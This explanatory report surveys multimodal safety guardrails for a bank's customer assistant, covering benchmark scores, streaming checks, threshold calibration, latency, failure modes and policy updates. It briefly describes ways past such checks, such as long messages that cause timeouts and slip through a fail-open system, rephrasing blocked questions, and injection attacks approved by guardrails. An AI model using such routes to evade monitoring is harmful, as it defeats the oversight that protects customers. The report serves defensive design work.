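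A length penalty applied only when both labels were correct and the answer exceeded 250 tokens (words or pieces of words):

penalty = 0.4 × tanh((length − 250) / 250)

The tanh function rises from 0 towards 1 as the answer gets longer. A correct answer of 500 tokens loses 0.4 × 0.76, or about 0.30, and scores 0.70. The penalty never exceeds 0.4, so a long answer with both labels right always scores higher than a short answer with only one right. Wrong answers carry no length penalty, so the model can still reason at length about cases it has not yet solved.

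For the 7B model, the second stage cut the average answer from 280 tokens to 177 and raised F1 on requests from 85.4 to 86.4. Reinforcement learning without the penalty reached 86.1 but did not shorten the answers. The main benefit was therefore speed, with little change in accuracy.

### What the scores measure

The table shows average F1 for detecting harmful requests. Qwen3-Omni is a general model that accepts all four modalities, and Llama Guard 4 is Meta's guardrail for text and images. The image, video and audio rows include some tests that pair the content with text.

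| Modality | GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | GuardReasoner-Omni 3B | Qwen3-Omni 30B | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 82.0 | 83.8 | 76.9 | 62.8 |
| Image | 92.4 | 91.9 | 47.4 | 38.8 |
| Video | 81.2 | 77.7 | 45.4 | 52.7 |
| Audio | 86.0 | 85.9 | 83.6 | not supported |

The 7B model averaged 72.9 on assistants' replies, which the bank's output guardrail would judge. Specialized guardrails can also still do better on the type of input they are built for. Qwen3Guard, a text-only guardrail, reached 84.3 on text requests.

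The image average depends heavily on one dataset. Zhu, Liu and colleagues weight each test by its size, and SPA-VL supplies 7,000 of the 14,638 image items. The 7B model scored 99.6 on SPA-VL, and its image average falls from 92.4 to 85.8 when that dataset is excluded. The older GuardReasoner-VL, which covers text and images, falls only from 76.1 to 75.0, so the new model's lead shrinks from about 16 points to 11.

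SPA-VL and 11 of the other 23 request tests, including ToxicChat, UnsafeBench, UCF-Crime and MuTox, are also sources of the training data. These datasets generally keep separate portions for training and testing, so the model didn't necessarily train on the test items. But both portions share the same kinds of content and labelling rules, which makes the scores a weaker guide to how the guardrail would handle a bank's customers. The result on HoliSafe, an image test from outside the training sources, is more reassuring. The 7B model scored 92.6 on it, against 74.4 for GuardReasoner-VL.

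GuardReasoner-Omni's audio average hides a different weakness, its low scores on MuTox, which measures toxicity in speech in many languages. The 3B and 7B versions scored only 42.2 and 45.4, although both beat Qwen3-Omni's 35.2. On Nemotron's audio test, Qwen3-Omni was slightly ahead, by 82.4 to 80.3. GuardReasoner-Omni scored above 98 on the other three audio tests, but Qwen3-Omni scored at least 94.9 on each, so those tests barely distinguish the models.

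OmniGuard has a similar problem. Its 7B version scored 43.7 on the English part of MuTox, with an accuracy of 75.4 per cent. These figures imply that in every 100 clips, it correctly flags about 10 harmful ones and misclassifies about 25. The same model scored 87.8 on a test of written prompts read aloud by a synthetic voice. A high audio score may therefore show only that a guardrail can recognise harmful text read aloud.

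GuardReasoner-Omni's weakest video results were on SafeSora, which pairs text prompts with generated videos. Its two versions scored 57.7 and 57.9, compared with 39.0 for Qwen3-Omni and 38.6 for Llama Guard 4. The 7B version scored much higher on UCF-Crime (89.9) and XD-Violence (95.9), but these datasets cover visible events such as fights and explosions. A customer might reasonably send the bank a video of a thief at a cash machine, and a guardrail that flags every robbery would block evidence the fraud team wants. A video of someone scrolling through an investment app shows no such event, and the breach would be in what the assistant says about it.

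The video tests also put the two rival models at a disadvantage. Llama Guard 4 doesn't accept video, so the team gave it 16 evenly spaced frames and counted the video as harmful if it flagged any of them. In a one-minute clip, a two-second event would fall between those frames 47 per cent of the time. Qwen3-Omni scored 0.0 on UCF-Crime and 0.3 on XD-Violence, but its instructions were to judge whether "the human user's request" was harmful. A crime video with no text contains no obvious request, so the near-zero scores may have more to do with the wording of the instructions than with the model's ability to recognise harmful video.

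GuardReasoner-Omni's standard prompt has no place for an organisation's policy. Zhu, Liu and colleagues list two tasks for future work: adapting to different policies and handling combinations of more than two modalities. The bank would need both to check a call in which the customer has also sent a photograph and typed a question.

### Training for combinations

OmniGuard returns a safety label, the categories that the content violates, and a written explanation. Zhu, Wen and colleagues trained it on about 210,000 samples, including text-image pairs, with explanations generated by larger models. They then trained a second version on the same samples with only the labels.

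The explanations helped a little on single modalities, raising average F1 from 75.7 to 77.2 on text, from 79.8 to 81.4 on video and from 63.7 to 65.8 on audio. They mattered more for combinations. Training on labels alone lowered the model's accuracy on two of the three cross-modal tests, which pair text with video and with audio, while training with explanations raised it on all three. A bank that fine-tunes a guardrail on labelled photographs and calls should therefore test combinations before and after, because accuracy on them might fall even when scores on each modality improve.

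The team reports accuracy alone for these three tests, as it does whenever a benchmark contains only unsafe items. A guardrail that flagged everything would score 100 per cent on such a benchmark, so the results give little indication of how often OmniGuard would block a harmless question about a harmless picture.

The team also removed one modality at a time from the training data. Without video training, the model's F1 on video was 76.6 instead of 78.9, which suggests that much of what it learned from the other modalities transfers to video. Removing text lowered its score on the prompts read aloud, another sign that this audio test largely measures understanding of text.

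OmniGuard scored 71.8 on SafeSora and GuardReasoner-Omni scored 57.9, but the scores are only loosely comparable because GuardReasoner-Omni was given each video with its text prompt, while OmniGuard was given only the video.

### Checking video against a written policy

SafeWatch comes closer to what the bank needs for video because it takes the deployer's policies as part of its input. Each policy has a core principle, lists of what it blocks and allows, and examples. The model processes the policies in parallel and gives them equivalent positions, so a policy's place in the list does not affect its influence. For each policy, the model also selects the most relevant parts of the frames and discards the rest. Removing up to 90 per cent of the visual data this way reduced accuracy by less than one point.

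Chen and colleagues trained SafeWatch on a dataset with six categories of unsafe video, and it averaged 72.6 per cent accuracy on real-world clips, against 43.4 for GPT-4o. On policies absent from the training data, its accuracy was 81.8 per cent for child safety, 87.8 for firearms and 78.5 for road accidents, compared with 77.0, 85.6 and 67.3 for GPT-4o. In a comparison of two simpler versions, including policy definitions during training raised average accuracy on new policies from 49.0 to 67.8 per cent.

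A third test is closest to the bank's targeted-support problem. When the team changed the policy slightly by declaring one subcategory safe, SafeWatch's accuracy fell eight points to 64.5 per cent. It was almost the same, at 64.7 per cent, when the team only reordered and reworded the original policies. SafeWatch seems to have been sensitive to wording in general, so the bank should test a rewritten policy even when its meaning has not changed. GPT-4o was more stable but much less accurate, scoring 41.7 and 43.1 per cent.

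SafeWatch checks video frames and has no audio input. If a customer films an app and asks a question aloud, the bank has to transcribe the question and check it with another guardrail. *SafeLens* (2026) also objects that guardrails such as SafeWatch and OmniGuard need a lot of training data and have several components to tune. It proposes combining fast and slow screening to reduce these demands.

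### Tone of voice and synthetic speech

*Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) describes a guardrail for businesses from the vendor FutureAGI that accepts text, images and audio. It uses a small general model with a separately trained adapter, a compact set of extra weights, for each of four risks: toxicity, sexism, privacy and prompt injection (instructions hidden in content to hijack a model). The bank could use the privacy adapter without the other three.

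Avinash and colleagues criticise transcripts for losing tone and background sound, and Protect processes the audio directly. But they made their training audio by running text samples through a speech synthesiser in various accents, emotions and speaking styles, and they copied each label from the written version. Angry and cheerful readings of the same sentence therefore had the same label. This training can make a guardrail robust to accents and noise, but it can't teach the guardrail when tone changes the verdict, and the paper describes focusing on meaning over "superficial acoustic properties" as a goal.

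Protect also found privacy breaches harder to detect in speech than in text or images. The version that returns only a label had an F1 for breaches of 78.3 on images, 69.3 on text and 60.4 on audio. The text and audio tests are nearly the same size and have almost the same share of breaches, so the nine-point difference between them is probably due to the audio itself. For the bank's card policy, transcribing the speech and counting digits may work better.

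The training data also contains no images with prompt injections, and the team excluded images paired with separate text, so Protect had no training on cases like the circled fund. The comparison with other guardrails covers only text. Protect had the highest accuracy in all four categories, narrowly ahead of GPT-4.1 on toxicity and privacy. However, Gemini had revised about a fifth of the text and image labels, and Protect had an advantage over its rivals because it trained on labels from the same process.

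Protect can return a label first and its explanation later. Half of its labels arrived within 65 milliseconds for text, 107 for images and 105 for audio, while a complete answer with its explanation typically took about 700 milliseconds. The bank can act on the label at once and store the explanation for a reviewer.

### Verdicts before the content ends

The bank can't wait until a live call ends to check it. The assistant's side is easier to check because its answer usually exists as text before it becomes speech. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guardrail that scores the user's request, any image and the reply so far after each completed sentence, and stops the reply if the score reaches the threshold. The bank could hold each sentence back from the speech synthesiser until it passes, so the caller wouldn't hear a flagged sentence such as "it would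 be sensible to move half the money".

*SentGuard* (2026) tested sentence-by-sentence checks on text. Averaged over five benchmarks, its guardrail caught 90.5 per cent of unsafe replies within the first two sentences, with a false-positive rate of 7.4 per cent while streaming. At that rate, a guardrail on a busy phone line would interrupt many harmless answers.

Guardrails that judge every word can also act too soon. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), annotators marked the first unsafe word or word fragment in 300 replies. Two existing guardrails trained on labels for individual words tended to stop replies before that point, apparently in reaction to keywords. Such a guardrail might cut off "You should move your pension only after speaking to an adviser" at "pension". *FreoStream* (2026) notes that a streaming guardrail has to decide without the rest of the reply. Waiting for the end of a sentence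 provides some of that context but adds a short delay.

Checking the caller's side is harder because some speech models are "full-duplex", meaning they listen and talk at the same time, and they may begin answering before the caller has finished. A caller might say "Tell me what's in the cautious fund", pause, and add "and whether I should be in it". *When Intent Arrives Late* (2026) introduces a benchmark for cases like this, where the words that reveal the speaker's intent arrive late. An input guardrail that checked only the first part would pass the request, so the bank has to recheck the growing transcript after each addition.

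The same problem is more serious in live video. Cao and colleagues studied models that generate video in short chunks and show each chunk immediately. They measured exposure, the number of harmful frames that a viewer sees before the guardrail stops the video. In their method, a small model reads the generator's internal state and scores each chunk before it becomes visible, which adds about 2 milliseconds. If that score crosses a threshold, a video-language model examines the chunk, which takes about 320 milliseconds. Only the second model can stop the video.

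They compared the options on 599 videos of 81 frames, or about five seconds each.

| Check | Harmful frames shown, average per unsafe video | Frames examined per harmless video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 0 |
| Image classifier on nearly every frame | 9.4 | 80.3 |
| Video model on every chunk | 0.9 | 80.1 |
| Video model on chunks the small model flags | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| Video model on random chunks | 37.2 | 4.8 |

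The two-step method let through about 1.5 more harmful frames than checking everything, but did a fifteenth of the work on harmless videos. The results from random selection show that this saving depends on choosing the right chunks. The result was similar when people labelled 70 complete videos without seeing the automatic verdicts. By their labels, 48.6 harmful frames got through with no check and 3.1 with the two-step method.

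The method did less well when the harm was harder to anticipate. On requests that never named any harm, it let through 3.3 harmful frames per video, while a simple image classifier sampling twice a second let through 2.1. When the request changed partway through a video, the method let through 6.6, compared with 1.5 when the video model checked every chunk. The small model reacted too weakly to the change, possibly because the generator's memory still held the harmless opening.

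The bank could not apply the first step to clips from customers, because that step depends on the internal state of the model that generates the video. The bank can do without it as long as customers upload finished clips and can wait a few seconds for an answer. If the bank later offered live video calls, it would need another signal that takes little compute to decide when to run the more compute-intensive check.

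## Setting thresholds and time limits

Most of the guardrails the bank could choose return a score, and the bank has to decide what happens at each score. Suppose it sets two thresholds for the advice policy, so that a drafted reply is sent if it scores below 0.5, goes to a member of staff between 0.5 and 0.7, and is blocked above 0.7. The pension reply, which scored 0.9, would be blocked. A vaguer draft such as "Many people your age hold some of this fund" might score 0.6 and go to staff for review. A customer using chat may accept that wait, but a caller probably won't, so the phone line may need a single threshold and a standard reply for everything above it.

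### Why most flags can be wrong

If the assistant receives a million requests a day and one in a thousand breaks a policy, there are 1,000 violations and 999,000 permitted requests. A guardrail with 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-positive rate correctly flags 900 requests and wrongly flags 9,990, so only about 8 per cent of its flags are correct. The last column of the table assumes that staff spend two minutes on each flag.

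| False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Staff time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 363 hours |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% | 63 hours |

The second row assumes that recall stays at 90 per cent, which would require a better guardrail. With the same guardrail, the bank can cut false positives only by raising the threshold, which also lowers recall.

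Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, combines the two kinds of error in one formula:

cost per request = (1 − π) × false-positive rate + π × λ × (1 − recall)

Here π is the share of requests that violate the policy, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false flag. With no guardrail, the bank's expected loss per request is 0.001λ. With the guardrail in the first row, it is 0.00999 + 0.0001λ, which is lower only if λ exceeds about 11. A bank that considers a miss no worse than a false flag would be better off without this guardrail.

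Suppose a higher threshold cuts the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent and recall to 60 per cent. The higher threshold is better unless a miss is at least 30 times as bad as a false flag. Missing bad pension advice might well be that bad, while missing a card number read back to its owner might not, so the two policies could reasonably have different thresholds.

### Choosing a threshold from permitted requests

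The usual method is to try thresholds on a labelled sample and keep one that meets the target. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, compared this with conformal calibration, which uses only permitted examples. The guardrail scores *n* of them, and each new request x then gets a rank:

p(x) = (1 + number of permitted examples that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1)

For a target false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the guardrail flags requests with a p-value of 0.01 or less. With 1,000 examples, it flags a request only if nine or fewer of them score at least as high as the request. If new permitted requests resemble the examples, the false-positive rate will average no more than 1 per cent. The method does not guarantee any level of recall.

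Bista and colleagues tested both methods on flagging phishing and spam in public collections of emails. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that each email was phishing, it used only 11 different values. A threshold tuned in the usual way for 1 per cent false positives produced 4.0 per cent on the test emails. Conformal calibration produced 0.8 per cent, but recall fell from 93.8 to 87.5 per cent. GPT-4o used only ten values, and the conformal threshold gave it a recall of 56.4 per cent at 0.1 per cent false positives. The next available threshold would have given 1.5 per cent false positives, above the target. Averaging three varied runs produced finer scores and raised recall to 73.2 per cent, but tripled the number of calls.

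A small model trained for the task produced 1,176 different values, and the two methods gave almost the same result. The bank can avoid most of this problem by computing scores from the model's logits, as Shieldstral does, instead of asking a model to state a number. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of score for a general model that answered without reasoning first. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, recall across nine safety tests averaged 30.6 per cent with scores from the logits and 10.0 per cent with stated confidence, which had zero recall on five of the tests.

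Bista and colleagues also map ranks to actions. By default, requests with p above 0.10 pass without review, and the strictest tier automatically blocks those at 0.005 or below. At a million requests a day, these defaults could cause almost 100,000 permitted requests to be reviewed by staff or blocked automatically, so the bank would need a much narrower review band.

### What a calibrated score means

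A guardrail is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Among verdicts with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 per cent should be correct. A score of 0.1 counts as 90 per cent confidence that the content is permitted. Expected calibration error sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts:

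ECE = Σ (verdicts in bin / all verdicts) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose 600 verdicts have an average confidence of 95 per cent and are right 90 per cent of the time, and another 400 have an average confidence of 70 per cent and are right 60 per cent of the time. The calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10, or 7 percentage points.

A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the logits by a single number fitted on labelled examples. The logits for the pension reply were 2.7 and 0.5. A temperature of 2 halves them, and the score falls from 0.90 to 0.75. The ranking of items stays the same, so the correction cannot improve the trade-off between recall and false positives. The bank would also have to lower its threshold from 0.70 to 0.60 to keep the same decisions.

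*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports a calibration error of 4.3 per cent for its guardrail, ResponseGuard, which returns a score without writing out any reasoning. Fitting a single temperature reduced the error to 1.5 per cent. General-purpose models need more correction. All six that Hu tested were overconfident, and fitting a separate temperature for each cut their calibration errors by factors of 2.8 to 6.0.

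A guardrail with low calibration error can still miss many violations. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest error before correction of the five models in Hu's main ranking, but it missed 54 per cent of harmful items. Calibration also depends on how common violations are. About half of Hu's test items were harmful. If a score of 0.9 is right nine times in ten on such a test, it would be right less than 1 per cent of the time on traffic with one violation per thousand items, even if the harmful and harmless items were otherwise similar to those in the test. The bank should not read a vendor's calibrated 0.9 as a 90 per cent chance of a breach.

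### What reasoning does to the scores

ResponseGuard's main competitor in the tests was GuardReasoner-VL-3B, which writes out its reasoning before each verdict. GuardReasoner's scores were at zero or one in 99.8 per cent of cases, which left almost no range for setting a threshold. With false positives limited to 1 per cent, it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

The two guardrails are built on different models, so the difference in their results may not be due to reasoning. Chegini and colleagues provide better evidence because they ran the same models with and without reasoning. A fine-tuned safety classifier was more accurate overall with reasoning, but at a 1 per cent false positive rate it caught 13.8 per cent of unsafe text, compared with 40.0 per cent without reasoning. At its default threshold, the reasoning version caught 76.9 per cent of unsafe text and flagged 15.3 per cent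 of safe text. At that rate, the bank would get about 153,000 false flags a day.

To find the cause, the team interrupted the reasoning after each token and recorded the probability the model then gave that the message was unsafe. For one harmless message, this rose from 9 to 99 per cent as the reasoning went on. Moving a threshold cannot easily separate mistakes made with near certainty from correct verdicts. The 90 per cent recall in the bank's example now looks too high. At 40 per cent recall, the guardrail would catch 400 of the day's 1,000 violations, and 96 per cent of its flags would be false.

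Averaging the scores from running with and without reasoning may help. The team tried this on a different task, checking whether answers matched their source documents. On one dataset, recall at a 1 per cent false-positive rate was 26.6 per cent without reasoning, 70.6 per cent with it and 79.2 per cent with the average, so reasoning does not always lower recall at strict thresholds.

Unlike a bare score, a reasoning guardrail's written explanation can point a reviewer to the sentence that broke the rule and give the bank something to examine when a customer complains. It is less clear how far such explanations reflect the real cause of a verdict. When the ResponseGuard study regenerated the rival guardrail's reasoning, only 2.5 per cent of its verdicts on text changed, and 7.8 per cent on images. The study takes this as a sign that the reasoning may largely be an afterthought, but the result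 is weak evidence either way, because good reasoning would also reach the same verdict twice.

ResponseGuard took 67.6 milliseconds per verdict, and the reasoning guardrail took 10.12 seconds. At the slower speed, checking a million requests a day would require about 117 graphics processors, each handling one request at a time. Explaining only the 10,890 flagged requests would require fewer than two. The bank would do better to run a fast guardrail on everything and generate explanations only for flags and complaints. It may also be worth giving photographs a slower second check, since the reasoning guardrail was more accurate on harmful requests overall (an F1 of 78.7 against 75.9), mostly because of images.

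### How much delay a check may add

A customer waits for the input check, the guarded model and the output check in turn. Uber wanted at least 90 per cent of its guardrail calls to finish within 100 milliseconds. Services from OpenAI and Anthropic could not consistently meet that limit, so Pal and colleagues compared models that Uber could run itself, using ordinary, out-of-scope and hostile requests to one of the company's assistants.

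| Model | Median time | Legitimate requests approved | Out-of-scope requests approved | Attacks approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81 ms | 49–67% | 5% | 11% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (chosen) | 95 ms | 99–100% | 5% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 150 ms | 96–99% | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 168 ms | 77–84% | 0.5% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 170 ms | 85–93% | 0% | 7% |

The fastest model blocked at least a third of legitimate requests. The 95-millisecond model has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, which explains why it could be faster than much smaller models. The 150-millisecond model let through fewer than half as many attacks, but Pal and colleagues preferred the 95-millisecond model because the slower one exceeded the time limit.

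On the bank's traffic, the faster model would probably be the better choice even if time did not matter. On randomly sampled legitimate requests, it approved 99 per cent and the slower model approved 96 per cent. Across 999,000 legitimate requests a day, the slower model would therefore wrongly block about 30,000 more. If all 1,000 violations were attacks, it would stop about 80 more of them. A bank facing many more attacks, or much more costly ones, could reasonably choose the slower model.

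Uber later cut the time further. The guardrail outputs a single token, and about 93 per cent of each input is the same instructions and policy text, which the system processes once and reuses. On one processor handling 5 to 50 requests a second, the median response time was 19 to 25 milliseconds, and 90 per cent of calls finished within about 61 milliseconds, excluding network delays. The system also rejects the 2.1 per cent of prompts that exceed 4,096 tokens before they reach the model. At the bank, such a limit could block a customer who pastes in a long statement.

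Running separate checks at the same time also shortens the wait. If the advice check takes 90 milliseconds and the card check takes 60, the customer waits 90 instead of 150.

### When the guardrail gives no answer

When a guardrail crashes, times out or returns unreadable output, a system that fails open lets the content through unchecked, and one that fails closed blocks it. In a ten-minute outage, the bank would receive about 6,900 requests. Failing open would let through about seven violations, while failing closed would block almost 6,900 permitted requests.

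Products differ in what they do by default when a guardrail check fails. LangWatch, whose gateway runs checks between an application and its model, fails closed unless the customer chooses otherwise. It waits up to 5 seconds for a check on a whole request or reply, but only 50 milliseconds for each piece of a streamed reply. At least a tenth of Uber's guardrail calls would exceed the shorter limit. TrueFoundry lets customers block on both violations and guardrail errors, block only on violations, or only log. Elsewhere in its documentation, TrueFoundry says that guardrail errors do not block requests by default. Cisco's *Fail modes* recommends failing open on developers' laptops and failing closed in strict production systems.

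The bank could fail open on the input check if the output check is still running. If the output check fails, the bank could fail closed, sending a standard reply and offering a human adviser. The figure of seven violations in the outage example also depends on failures being unrelated to content. An attacker who found that very long messages cause timeouts could use them to get past a system that fails open.

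Setting an output limit too low can disable a guardrail in a way that is easy to miss. A bank that uses a general reasoning model as its guardrail might cap the model's output because it needs only a number. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 prompts each with a limit of 16 output tokens. None returned a valid score. Hidden reasoning counts towards the limit, so the models used all 16 tokens before writing the number and returned empty text. With a limit of 500 tokens, two of the models returned 100 valid scores each and the third returned 99.

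Leong's software treated an empty reply as 1.0, the most dangerous score, so at first several models seemed to flag everything. Software that treated it as 0 would have passed every attack without an error message. The software should record an empty reply as a failed check and apply the bank's chosen rule for failures.

A token limit tested only on harmless prompts can be too low for attacks. With o3, half the scores were valid at a limit of 46 tokens for simple harmless questions and 117 tokens for attacks. By Leong's fitted curves, a limit of 60 tokens would give valid scores for about 90 per cent of harmless prompts but only about 6 per cent of attacks. The attacks also contained strings of nonsense text, so the prompts' length may matter more than their harmfulness. Newer models may need different limits.

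### A separate threshold for each modality

The same score can mean different things for text and images. At a shared threshold, ResponseGuard flagged too many harmless images. Its precision averaged 81.7 per cent on text and 67.7 per cent on images, while its recall fell only from 87.1 to 81.9 per cent.

An overall false-positive rate can hide differences between types of input. Suppose 90 per cent of the bank's requests are text, with a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent, and 10 per cent are photographs, with a rate of 5.5 per cent. The average is 1 per cent, but the guardrail wrongly blocks photographs 11 times as often as text. Conformal calibration does not solve this problem if the calibration examples come from a different source than the live requests. When Bista and colleagues calibrated a classifier on one collection of legitimate emails and tested it on another, the false-positive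 rate was 2.1 per cent, against a target of 1 per cent. Typed messages and phone calls probably differ more than two collections of emails do.

Thresholds are also harder to set for video and streamed replies, because the guardrail checks each item many times. If a guardrail wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of single photographs, and the bank applies the same threshold to 60 frames of a clip, it could wrongly flag up to 6 per cent of harmless clips. The true figure would be lower, since neighbouring frames look alike. When ResponseGuard checked replies after every sentence at a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 95.0 per cent of harmful replies but also 28.5 per cent of harmless ones. The bank should therefore measure false positives per clip, call or reply.

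Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 permitted examples for calibration, with people reviewing everything until the bank has them. The bank needs such a set for each modality, and a new one whenever the guardrail changes. It also needs known violations to measure recall. A random sample of 1,000 requests would contain only about one violation, so staff would have to collect or write the rest. About 140 violations per modality would be enough to estimate a recall near 90 per cent to within five points.

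Off-the-shelf filters may not offer a setting for every modality. Microsoft's Azure content filter has separate severity levels for text and images, but it does not check the prompts and outputs of audio models such as Whisper. A bank that transcribed calls with Whisper would have to run the transcripts through a text check itself and set the threshold using real transcripts, including their recognition errors.

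## Updating a guardrail after launch

Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant what it would cost to move her pension to another provider. The assistant drafts "The exit charge is 1 per cent of the fund", the output guardrail blocks the draft as advice, and she complains. The block was probably a mistake, because the bank's policy allows the assistant to explain what a product costs. But a hasty correction could do more harm than the mistake. If the bank allowed all replies about leaving a pension, the guardrail would also pass advice such as "The charge is only 1 per cent, so it's worth moving".

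### From a complaint to a full release

Uber's release procedure for Persona Guardrail shows how a company can update a guardrail with less risk. An update usually changes the lists of allowed and forbidden intents, not the model. A new product feature, a new attack, a shift in traffic or a confirmed error can each start an investigation, but none of them automatically changes the live policy.

Updating a guardrail has to start with confirming that it made an error. Uber gives a stronger model the policy and the conversation, but not the guardrail's verdict, and asks whether the conversation was permitted. People then review the cases where the two models disagree, plus a sample where they agree, since both can make the same mistake. Pal and colleagues count a disagreement as an error only once reviewers confirm it.

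The bank's staff would next look for similar cases, perhaps 60 replies about charges. They would use some to write the change and hold back the rest to test it. Near-duplicates and messages from the same conversation must go in the same group, or the staff would be testing the change partly on the examples they used to write it. Uber also limits how many examples can come from one source, so that a single user cannot steer the policy.

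Engineers edit a clone of the live policy rather than the policy itself. A model may group the errors and propose new wording, but it cannot alter the labels, approve its own proposal or change the live policy. At the bank, the new wording might be "The reply may state an exit charge and explain how the provider calculates it, but may not say whether the charge is worth paying."

The draft then has to meet preset limits on three sets of held-out cases. The first contains clear cases that every version must get right, such as "At 58 it would be sensible to move half the money", which it must block. The second contains attacks and borderline cases, and the third is a sample of live traffic. If the draft passes, a person reviews it before it goes any further, and the bank would record that person's approval in its audit trail.

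Uber releases the policy as a frozen snapshot, a copy of the allowed and forbidden lists for both requests and replies. Later edits to the draft do not affect the snapshot, so customers get the version that passed the tests. Because the snapshot is a configuration file, engineers can release or withdraw it without redeploying the model.

The snapshot first runs in shadow mode, judging a sample of live traffic while the old policy still makes the decisions. Suppose the bank tests 10,000 requests this way and the two policies disagree on 50. Where they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so staff only need to review the 50 disagreements to tell which policy is better. If the new policy is right on 42 and wrong on 8, it makes 34 fewer errors than the old one. The bank should still read those eight, in case the new policy would have let forbidden advice through.

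Shadow mode is much better at finding wrong blocks than missed violations, because those 10,000 requests would contain only about ten violations. It also can't show how customers react to the new verdicts, such as whether they rephrase a blocked question until it passes.

For that, the bank needs the next stage, in which the new policy makes the decisions for a small share of chats, perhaps 5 per cent. If the results get worse, engineers stop the rollout and restore the previous snapshot. Otherwise the new policy becomes the active one. Pal and colleagues do not compare this procedure with a simpler one, so the case for each stage is based more on reasoning than on measurement.

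### Retraining on failures found in live traffic

Editing the policy does not help if the guardrail learned fixed categories from labelled data. Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, sells a guardrail of this kind, a text model with 1.7 billion parameters. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SESG, the system that has produced most of the guardrail's updates since April 2026. SESG deals with familiar harmful requests disguised in new ways and with new categories of harmful content in ordinary language.

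Sangfor's security staff collect new disguises from customers, internal exercises and published research. For new categories, SESG also searches live traffic for conversations unlike anything in the training data. It converts each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the ten most similar training examples:

novelty(x) = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over the 10 nearest training examples

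Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A conversation whose ten nearest neighbours have an average similarity of 0.55 scores 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. To set the cut-off, SESG scores every training example against all the others and takes the 99th percentile. If the cut-off is 0.40, SESG keeps this conversation for further analysis because its score is higher.

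Even if live traffic looked exactly like the training data, about 1 per cent of it, or 10,000 requests a day at the bank, would exceed this cut-off. SESG therefore groups similar conversations and sends staff only groups of at least 30. Staff decide whether each group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change or noise.

This search would probably miss most breaches of the bank's advice policy. A reply that recommends a fund uses nearly the same words as one that describes it, so the recommendation would score as familiar. Ming and colleagues acknowledge that new categories come mainly from customers, such as a bank that noticed the guardrail was allowing requests for help with gambling.

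Once staff confirm a failure and supply at least 30 examples, three language models generate about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful. For a new category, the harmless half covers the same topic, so a request for help with gambling might appear alongside a request for material that discourages it. For a new disguise, the generator infers the rewriting rules and applies them to both harmful and harmless requests, so the guardrail should learn that the disguise alone is not a violation. Automatic checks return malformed or mislabelled examples for repair.

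SESG next rebalances the batch towards the deployed guardrail's errors. The guardrail judges each example eight times. An example is hard if any of the eight verdicts is wrong or if average confidence is 0.8 or lower, and SESG keeps all the hard examples. It adds easy ones equal to a quarter of the hard ones for the label that the guardrail handles worse, and to half for the other label. In the gambling update, where the old guardrail missed most harmful requests, the published totals imply this selection:

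| Examples | Hard, all kept | Easy, added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,520 | 380 | 1,900 |
| Harmless | 560 | 280 | 840 |
| Both | 2,080 | 660 | 2,740 |

The new guardrail reached an F1 of 98.6 with these examples, compared with 97.3 with the full 4,000 and 90.1 with the hard examples alone. Swapping the two rates lowered F1 to 94.0. In another update, the swap lowered F1 by only 1.2 points, and the full batch did as well as the selection. Including easy examples clearly helps, but the main benefit of leaving some out is a smaller training set.

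SESG trains a new model from the original base, using all the data it has kept so far. It then tests the model on the new scenario and on held-out cases from earlier ones. If F1 on the new scenario is below 90, SESG goes back and generates more data. The model is ready for release if F1 is at least 95 on the new scenario and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Otherwise, the model gets a round of reinforcement learning that penalizes misses more heavily than false alarms.

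The check on earlier scenarios compares each candidate with the previous version, so a loss of four points per update could pass every time and add up to 24 points over six updates. This did not happen at Sangfor, where F1 on the first new scenario was 96.7 after the update for that scenario and 96.2 five updates later, and scores on six general safety tests barely changed. A bank could prevent this accumulation by comparing each candidate with the best score of any earlier version.

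Across six scenarios, F1 rose from 22–84 before the updates to 96–99 afterwards. An update took 16 hours, or 24 with reinforcement learning, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Staff spent about two hours of each update confirming the failure and preparing examples. Timing starts only when staff begin that work, so the figures exclude the time before anyone notices the problem.

From April to June 2026, SESG closed 14 of 15 new scenarios. Before that, staff could handle three or four a month. The remaining scenario involved a language in which the generating models were weak, and SESG passed it to staff after two failed attempts. The system covers only single requests and single exchanges. Its release test uses stored cases, so a bank would still want a shadow run before release.

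### When a model helps choose its own training data

SESG uses the deployed guardrail to help select training examples for its successor, and this can magnify labelling mistakes. If a generated example has the wrong label, a correct judgement by the guardrail looks like an error, so SESG keeps the example as a hard case.

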